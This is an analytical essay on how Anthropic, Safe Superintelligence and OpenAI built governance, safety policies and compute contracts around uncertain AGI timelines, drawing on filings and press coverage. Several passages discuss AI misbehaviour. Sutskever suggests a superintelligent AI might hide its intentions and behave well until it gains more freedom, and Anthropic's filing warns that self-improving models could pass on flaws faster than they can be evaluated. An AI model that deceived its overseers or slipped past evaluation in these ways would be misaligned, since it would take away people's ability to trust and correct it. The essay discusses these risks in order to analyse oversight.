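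Uncertainty about when AGI would arrive did damage even if everyone was sincere. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it hoped the capped-profit structure would last until the mission was complete, but allowed for changes "as the world changes". The announcement set no budget or year after which the board would have to ask whether raising more money still served the public. When AGI turned out to cost more and take longer than expected, the people running the company were the ones who wanted to change the terms, and the caps were gone within seven years.

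## Anthropic: safety rules tied to capability, control tied to a trust

Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with six former colleagues. They made it a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors, so it has never had a nonprofit parent or profit caps. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not.

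Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has safety rules that tighten as Claude becomes more capable. A trust elects most of its directors, and since 2026 a single share has also given the founders a majority of the votes on most other matters. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic explained who controls it in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November.

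### A purpose with no finish line

Anthropic's legal purpose does not mention AGI. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Willison (2026) found that later versions replaced that ending with "the long term benefit of humanity". Maintaining AI is an ongoing task, so Anthropic's purpose has no completion point at which someone's rights must change.

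Anthropic sometimes words its mission differently. When it appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee, it described the mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". A transition has an end, so this wording implies a dangerous period that will pass. But Anthropic's structure doesn't require anyone to identify when that period begins or ends.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* quotes the draft prospectus, in which Anthropic expects such AI to "exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human help. This is a higher standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's top tenth of professionals. "Nearly all" is as vague as OpenAI's "most", but the vagueness matters much less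 for Anthropic because none of the main voting rights depends on whether powerful AI exists.

The drawback is that outsiders have no clear way to show that Anthropic has failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the S-1. Anthropic also warns investors there that it may not achieve this purpose. The newspaper compares the purpose to Google's early motto, "Don't be evil", which it thinks gave way to commercial pressure.

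Anthropic's leaders do have dates in mind. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. Soon afterwards, he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was a few years away.

### Thresholds in place of dates

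Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability triggers, which required Anthropic to have specified safeguards in place if a model could do a specified dangerous thing. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect that May, tied safety rules to what a model could do. One threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only basic technical training. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model over the weapons threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards, which included stronger defences against misuse and against theft of its weights, the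 numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic also had to notice when a model was getting close to a capability threshold. It promised a full assessment whenever a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power. Six months' worth of improvements to an existing model also required an assessment.

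GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic could write these rules without predicting when models would become dangerous. The safeguards were due once a model could help a novice build a weapon, whether that happened in 2026 or 2046, and until then Anthropic could sell Claude without paying for them. Founders who disagreed about the date by decades could therefore have signed the same policy.

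Tying safety rules to capability replaces the problem of predicting a date with that of testing whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although it had not established that it had. This was the cautious choice, and it suggests the policy affected what the company did. But the trigger depended on a judgement by the company that would bear the cost of the safeguards.

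A capability trigger also needs to leave enough time between the warning and the danger to build the safeguard. If a safeguard takes a year to build but models go from clearly harmless to dangerous in six months, even a company with perfect tests must stop for six months or continue without the safeguard. Anthropic wrote its promise to pause for this situation.

### What changed in February 2026

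On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Among the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Models were passing quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more capable models were out before the trials finished.

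Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. Protecting a model's weights from the most capable states, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

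The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, some with outside review. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

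Anthropic's condition is nearly the opposite of the one in OpenAI's Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing only when a rival is ahead. Neither company's promise applies in a close race with no clear leader.

The ambiguous tests are a weak reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 more protection because it was unsure about the model, and it could have written that approach into the new policy. The argument about rivals is much stronger, but doesn't depend on what Anthropic learned from testing its models.

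By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions. Frequent revision makes sense while the science is changing quickly, but it means an outsider planning for 2028 can't assume the July 2026 rules will still be in force.

### How the trust gained its power

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the choice of directors away from people who would profit from the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors.

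According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees at first elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised certain sums. Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event, by 2027.

That schedule carried the risk that AGI would arrive before the trust had a majority on the board, as would have happened if it had arrived in 2024. The fundraising milestones partly reduced that risk, because a company whose AI improves unexpectedly fast will probably also raise money fast.

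The trustees do not manage the company. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trustees could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once they had elected three directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that this is still true under the S-1. The trust elects and removes the directors who hold most of the board's seats, and the board decides who runs Anthropic.

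Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less certain than Israel that the company was safe from a crisis like OpenAI's. Asked whether one could happen there, she said, "Yes, I think we could." The directors must consider shareholders' interests, but they know who chose them and why.

Other critics worried that the trust was too weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the S-1, argues that an agreement of this kind could easily leave trustees without real power, even if its drafters didn't intend it to. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large.

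The S-1 did not remove that worry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A separate class of stock gives employees votes on special matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, staff could help override the trustees by voting, without the pressure campaign that OpenAI's staff needed in 2023, and the trust is better protected against outside investors than against Anthropic's own staff.

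thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was among the early trustees.

Because one holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some independence rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominations and governance committee. The arrangement was meant to limit insiders' influence over the board, but it has given an insider a seat she could not normally hold.

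### The founders' share

The seven founders hold their power through a company called Founder LLC. It owns a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Those matters include the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. In the draft, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

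Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore outvote every public shareholder. If four founders left and the other three still decided by majority, two of them could outvote every public shareholder.

The founders' control ends some time after fewer than three of them remain. Fortune reported in October that the delay is 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times gives about three years. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission acquires the trust's stock. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

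### Who would be in charge, and when

The founders' share, the trust and the safety policy suit different arrival dates for powerful AI. The table compares arrival by 2028 with no arrival by 2060.

| Part of the design | What starts or ends it | Powerful AI by 2028 | None by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | No end date | Applies | Applies |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | A model's abilities, under rules Anthropic can rewrite | Little time to build safeguards | Plenty of time, probably under very different rules |
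| Founders' share | Ends after fewer than three founders remain | Founders almost certainly in control | Founders probably gone |
| Trust's board majority | Built up from 2023, with no end date | In place | In place, unless somebody has changed it |

The founders' share makes most sense if the decisive years are close. thezvi expects the share to last well beyond when Anthropic foresees the most dramatic changes. An investor who accepts the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher is mainly deciding whether to rely on seven named people, while an investor who expects AGI after 2050 should examine the trust more closely.

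Timing also affects how serious a dispute between the founders and the trust would be. If AGI were decades away, they could spend a year fighting over a bad decision, in court if necessary, and still correct it. If AI systems were about to start building their successors, whoever ran the company during that year could settle the question before a court ruled.

### What Anthropic told its investors

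Anthropic devoted 93 of the S-1's 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which went public in June and owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Lawyers have good reason to list too many risks, since a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue, but few companies warn, as Anthropic does, that their industry's products could pose "existential risks to humanity".

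CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build AI. The company said that such AI could pass on its flaws, that these might be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". That would undermine the Responsible Scaling Policy, because its thresholds offer no protection if a model crosses one before anyone has finished testing the previous model.

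Anthropic is nevertheless heading that way. According to thezvi, its core business plan is to "close the loop" by having its models improve its models, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

Anthropic also told investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. Yet it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). New models bring in customers, and Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power whether or not it uses that power.

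Anthropic's spending on safety is hard to judge. Wang and Soni found no figure for it in the draft, where Anthropic called the returns on safety work unclear. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week in July, but that figure leaves out salaries, and a single week may not be typical.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. He went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to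 reach agreement with authoritarian states.

Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. That delay matters a great deal to someone who expects those levels soon, but it is within the margin of error of a forecast with a median date of 2050.

He published a second part on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. This time he asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block dangerous training. He also wanted a minimum wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that letting a model build its successor without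 human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

The wait starts when a company has a much stronger model, whatever the year, and runs for a set number of days. It also limits how often AI can improve itself. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Human researchers would have those weeks to study each model before it influenced the next.

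But the limit applies only to the number of steps, so a single generation could still bring an enormous improvement. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". The law would therefore need a measure of strength that developers could not easily game.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. A 14-day delay would still allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now the rule is more of a trial than a limit on the pace of development. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's basic training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It paused general releases of new frontier models until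 it was better at detecting misuse.

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead. He says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American laboratories had to wait, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead, although the laboratories would lose less if they did other useful work while waiting. This helps explain why he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

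The proposals drew criticism both from people who fear AI and from people who fear regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but never addresses aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also expects that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers will protect those companies from competition. The objection about officials is serious because an agency that can extend a wait indefinitely can also favour one laboratory over another.

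thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, comes from the other side. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how he would know. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. His answer would show whether his real objection is to being overtaken or to stopping at all.

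### Whether the promise was ever a commitment

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

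A promise that a company drops as the danger approaches may never have been a commitment. Anthropic gave up very little by promising in 2023 to pause for dangerous models, because it had none. If Amodei's forecasts are right, the promise would have become a serious constraint in 2026 or 2027. A company that writes its own capability trigger can cancel it at any time, and has the most reason to do so just before it takes effect.

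The promise was also less absolute than people remember. The 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, though Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The February revision extended this exception.

Anthropic replies that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. There is some evidence for this. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also long held that it must build the most advanced models to do useful safety research on them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described this position in 2023.

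But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The reply is therefore a better defence of the current policy than of the original promise. If a unilateral pause would always have been a mistake, Anthropic should not have promised one to reassure the public, its recruits and its investors.

Anthropic's conduct since February does not fully fit the reply either. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said probably used up much of a several-month lead. He also described the six-week training delay as "very substantial". So Anthropic still slows down alone when it chooses, at some disadvantage to itself, though it has not promised to.

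Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions the value of the latest delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. Anthropic's S-1 listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, and after the company went public Amodei presented the delay as an example for others. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Outside evaluators could check the rest if Anthropic gave them full access, but thezvi says laboratories have so far given less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and Anthropic alone will decide whether it is satisfied.

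## Safe Superintelligence: a company with no product until the goal is reached

Anthropic sells Claude partly because frontier research costs more than donors would give. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), by contrast, planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Ilya Sutskever founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI.

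Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, in what Hetzner (2024) calls a failed mutiny. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, traces the quarrel to Sutskever's wish to develop models more slowly and keep OpenAI a nonprofit. His own company is an ordinary start-up with venture investors, but he tried to do without a product instead of returning to the nonprofit form.

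### One goal, one product and no date

SSI's website has long held little more than a short mission statement. SSI says there that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and claims that its business model keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

SSI's sales depend on a capability trigger. The company will have something to sell once it has built a safe superintelligence, whether that happens in 2028 or 2058. Anthropic published the thresholds for its safety rules, but SSI's statement does not define superintelligence or explain how anyone would establish that one was safe. It also does not describe the business model. It promises that safety will always stay ahead of capability but gives no measure of either, so outsiders can check only whether SSI has sold anything.

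The worry behind the plan is reasonable, since commercial pressure had already changed the work of both OpenAI and DeepMind. Without customers, SSI has no launch dates to meet and no sales staff asking for features. But it still has to pay for researchers and computing, and it doesn't have a rich parent company, as DeepMind does.

### Who pays for the wait

SSI has raised money three times that outsiders know of.

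| Date | Amount | Reported valuation | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Not reported |
| Early 2025 | $2 billion | $30–32 billion | About 20 |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, according to press reports | $32 billion, probably from the previous round | More than 50 by August |

The valuation rose sixfold between the first two rounds, although SSI had no product at either. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, attributes the investment mainly to Sutskever. He had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one at OpenAI. SSI was so secretive that it discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn, and job candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage.

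The chip company Nvidia provided the 2026 money. Neither side disclosed the sum, but Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* attributes the $5 billion figure to Bloomberg. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist*'s total of $8 billion for all three rounds, while Globes gives $7 billion. On either total, SSI has raised roughly $150 million per employee.

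SSI's first chief executive, Gross, left for Meta in July 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Sutskever replaced him and now runs the company with Levy. Sutskever later said that Meta had tried to buy SSI and that he had refused. So having no products did not protect SSI from a richer rival that wanted its people, but Sutskever had enough control to keep the company independent.

Other young laboratories have raised large sums before selling anything. According to Singh, *The Economist* counted 29 research start-ups, or "neolabs", founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. SSI is unusual in making it a policy to have no product until it reaches its goal. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, already offers a tool for customising AI models.

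### What each extra year costs

The later superintelligence arrives, the more times a company without revenue must ask investors for money. Suppose such a company has $4 billion and spends $1 billion a year. Each time the money runs out, it seeks another $4 billion, and there is an 80% chance that investors agree. Suppose also that the company is worth $32 billion today and that its investors want a return of 20% a year. The valuation is SSI's, but the other figures are assumed because SSI does not publish its costs.

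| Goal reached after | Total cost | Further rounds needed | Chance that all succeed | Value needed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3 billion | None | No round needed | $55 billion |
| 8 years | $8 billion | 1 | 80% | $138 billion |
| 15 years | $15 billion | 3 | 51% | $493 billion |

If the founders reach the goal in three years, they never have to raise money again and still have $1 billion left. If it takes eight, they must go back to investors halfway through with only unfinished research to show. If it takes fifteen, they must do this in the fourth, eighth and twelfth years. These dates depend on when the money runs out, and may come at a bad time for the research.

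The last column leaves out the new shares that later investors would receive, so the first investors would need an even higher value. The 80% chance is also unlikely to stay the same, since it might rise if the research visibly worked or fall each time the goal was not reached. Without products, SSI has no sales figures to show new investors and can only let them look at its research, as it did with Nvidia.

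### Sutskever's forecast and his two exceptions

In an interview in November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever when there would be a system that could learn as well as a person and become superhuman as a result. Sutskever said five to twenty years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. In the example above, reaching the early end of that range takes one more funding round and reaching the late end takes four. A venture fund that invested in 2024 would usually have to pay out by about 2034, before most of that range has passed.

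Sutskever told Patel that he still saw merit in going straight for superintelligence, because companies in the market have to race one another and accept difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might release something earlier, partly for the practical reason that timelines might turn out to be long. He also thought the public benefits from seeing powerful AI at work, since reading an essay about what AI will do affects people far less than watching an AI do it.

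These exceptions cover almost any forecast. If superintelligence is twenty years away, SSI may need products to fund the wait. If it is five years away, the public has little time to prepare and the greatest need to see what is coming. By late 2025, before he had anything to release, Sutskever was therefore openly treating the no-product plan as a default he was prepared to abandon, although the company's statement lists no exceptions.

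Sutskever also expected any release to be gradual, even under the original plan. He compared the first system to a very bright teenager, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Much of its learning would happen after people had begun to use it, so SSI would not finish a superintelligence in private before releasing it. The disagreement with other laboratories is about how capable the first released system should be.

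### From scarce ideas to a large computer

Sutskever's view of research helps explain why he thought a small company could delay releasing a product. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, summarises the history he gave Patel, in which researchers' ideas drove progress from 2012 to 2020 and larger models and more data drove it from 2020 to 2025. He argued that ideas were now becoming decisive again because AI still generalised much less well than people do. If progress depends on new ideas, a laboratory with $3 billion can compete with companies that have promised hundreds of billions for computing power.

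That advantage shrinks once an idea works and needs a large computer. On 27 July 2026, SSI announced that its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia's investment would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, using Nvidia's newest chips.

Operating without a product may become much more expensive once a company has found the idea it was looking for and needs more computing. Suppose half of the $1 billion a year in the earlier example pays for computing. Ten times as much computing at the same price would cost $5 billion a year and raise total spending to $5.5 billion, so the $4 billion reserve would last less than nine months instead of four years. The real increase should be smaller, because newer chips do more work for the money.

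Nvidia is an unusual investor because it also sells SSI its hardware. Globes expects Nvidia to get the investment back as SSI buys its processors. That probably makes Nvidia more willing than a venture fund to wait for SSI to earn revenue, but it also gives Nvidia a reason to want SSI to scale up whether or not its safety research is ready.

SSI and NVIDIA's joint announcement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), repeats the phrase "one goal and one product". But within days, in early August, Gavin Baker, an SSI investor who runs the firm Atreides, said on a podcast that SSI planned to launch its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI backer, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model of the year. He did not name it, and 机器之心 inferred the link to SSI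 from hints like these.

Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The article does not name its source for this, so it is weak evidence, but such pressure would be expected given SSI's funding. SSI appears to have made no public release by early December 2026. It may have missed Baker's date, or Baker may have been wrong about the plan.

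### Waiting or releasing in steps

SSI's record is better evidence on the financial question than on the safety question. A company can evidently raise $7 billion or $8 billion in just over two years without a product, at least if a scientist as famous as Sutskever runs it. AI was also attracting enormous investment throughout that period. Nobody yet knows whether SSI could raise money on similar terms in its twelfth year or after a stock market fall.

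Nothing public shows whether having no customers has made SSI's AI safer. The company published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心. SSI and Nvidia describe the work as leading to "robustly aligned" AI and say Nvidia saw the work before investing. But Nvidia sells chips and has an interest in research that needs many of them, and no outside safety evaluator has published an assessment.

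SSI neither sells products nor publishes its research, but the argument about commercial pressure supports only the decision not to sell. DeepMind published its work on Atari games and protein structures while it had no product of its own to sell. SSI could publish safety results, or let outside evaluators test its models, without taking on customers. There may be good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a dangerous method from spreading. SSI may also want to protect a lead over rivals, but that is a commercial pressure of the kind it said it had escaped.

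A stronger argument for waiting is that one company's release can hurry its rivals, as ChatGPT hurried Google. SSI has avoided this by keeping its models private. Each release also brings in users who expect a better version soon, which makes it harder for a company to stop later.

OpenAI, by contrast, has long favoured releasing models in steps so that society can adapt to them. Patel argued to Sutskever that engineers have mostly made things such as aircraft safer by studying failures in use, and rarely by thought alone. If SSI released nothing before superintelligence, its first chance to learn from public failures would come when they could do the most harm. Sutskever partly agreed, and said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance.

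Experience with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, however. In a speech described in TechRadar's *Quote of the day*, Sutskever hinted that a superintelligent AI might not be honest about its intentions. Such a system could behave well through years of limited use because it expected to gain more freedom. Gradual release would expose accidental faults much more reliably than deliberate deception. Long private testing has the same weakness, with fewer people looking for problems.

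How SSI's AI learns could matter more than when SSI releases it. Globes reports speculation that the company has found a way for a model to update its weights as it reads, whereas the weights of today's models mostly stay fixed after training. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant quoted by Globes, warns that constant learning could change such a model's nature unexpectedly. Tests before release would then cover only the model's starting state. Even ten years of private work could not show how the model would behave after six months in a hospital or a bank, so SSI would need to keep monitoring it after release.

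If superintelligence arrived early, SSI's funding problem would be solved, but it would face the harder problem that another company might get there first. SSI expects to have its larger computer by the summer of 2027. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The companies best placed to build one already have products and far more computing power than SSI. One of them could reach superintelligence while SSI still had billions in the bank, and SSI's years without customers would not have made that company's system any safer.

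## Buying computing power before the date is known

Safe Superintelligence put off buying a large computer until it thought its research was ready for one. Anthropic and OpenAI always have customers to serve and new models to train, so they order capacity long before they need it. Each order is a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. A company that signs one has to guess how much people will spend on AI by then.

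Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build a data centre or reserve space in one. Suppliers often want customers to promise a minimum payment before construction starts. Anthropic's costs are therefore largely fixed, while its customers mostly pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), the company can't serve its customers if chips arrive late, and it pays for idle computers if demand grows later than expected.

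Contracts for computing power can pay off without AGI, since weaker AI already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. But revenue in 2028 will depend heavily on what models can do by then. A buyer who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has reason to order far more than one who expects AGI after 2050.

### A large order or a small one

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the odds. A firm has $40 billion in cash and can order computing capacity costing either $100 billion or $50 billion a year. Each $1 of capacity can support $1.50 of sales, so the large order allows up to $150 billion in annual sales and the small one up to $75 billion. The table shows the firm's profit or loss for one year in billions of dollars.

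| AI progress | Demand | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 150 | +50 | +25 |
| Middling | 70 | −30 | +20 |
| Late | 30 | −70 | −20 |

If progress is late, a firm that placed the large order loses more money than it has and goes bankrupt. With the small order, it loses half its cash.

Suppose the firm sees a 30% chance of early progress, a 40% chance of middling progress and a 30% chance of late progress. The large order then loses $18 billion on average, while the small one makes $9.5 billion. If the chances are instead 70%, 20% and 10%, the large order makes $22 billion on average and the small one $19.5 billion. An optimistic firm might then choose the large order, but it would be accepting a 10% chance of ruin for an extra $2.5 billion on average.

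The large order does $25 billion better than the small one if progress is early and $50 billion worse otherwise, so it comes out ahead on average only if the chance of early progress is above two in three. That is a lot of confidence to place in a forecast, since experienced forecasters revise theirs by years within a few months.

Real contracts usually last longer than a year, which makes both orders riskier. If demand stayed at $70 billion for two years, the large order would lose $60 billion and bankrupt a firm that had survived the first year. Two late years would use up all the cash of a firm that had placed the small order.

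### Why Amodei did not order more

Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could get if he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Such AI ought to be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei answered by projecting Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years from that point. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the annual computing bill.

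He was fairly sure about the technology and much less sure how soon it would earn money. He thought the trillions might come one or two years after the AI existed, or possibly as many as five. If an AI discovered a cure for a disease, for example, somebody would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. A buyer could therefore correctly predict when AGI would arrive and still go bankrupt by misjudging how quickly customers would adopt it.

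Patel thought this caution fitted a ten-year forecast better than a two-year one. He argued that a company with such capable AI could use it for AI research or have it start businesses, without waiting for other firms to adopt it. Amodei replied that spending more on research brings diminishing returns, and that he found it hard to see the industry earning less than trillions by 2030. Patel's objection is a good reason to want the computers but a weaker reason to commit to buying them, because AI used for research does not bring in the money to pay the supplier.

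Amodei also explained that a company can use spare capacity for research. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand falls short, more of the capacity goes to research, so the company makes a loss but trains stronger models. If demand is higher than expected, the company makes more profit but has less capacity for research. A company that orders too much computing might therefore make its fastest technical progress while it is running out of money.

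### What Anthropic has ordered

Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm on A.I. Firms’ ‘YOLO’ Spending* (2025) reported that Amodei said in December 2025 that some AI companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless gambles. He described Anthropic as more conservative, although it had recently pledged $50 billion for American data centres. Its orders for computing power grew greatly over the following year.

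Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms that run into 2029. Hindustan Times quotes these two contracts, the company's best known, from the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026. The table adds three other large contracts and the conditions for leaving each one, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

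| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
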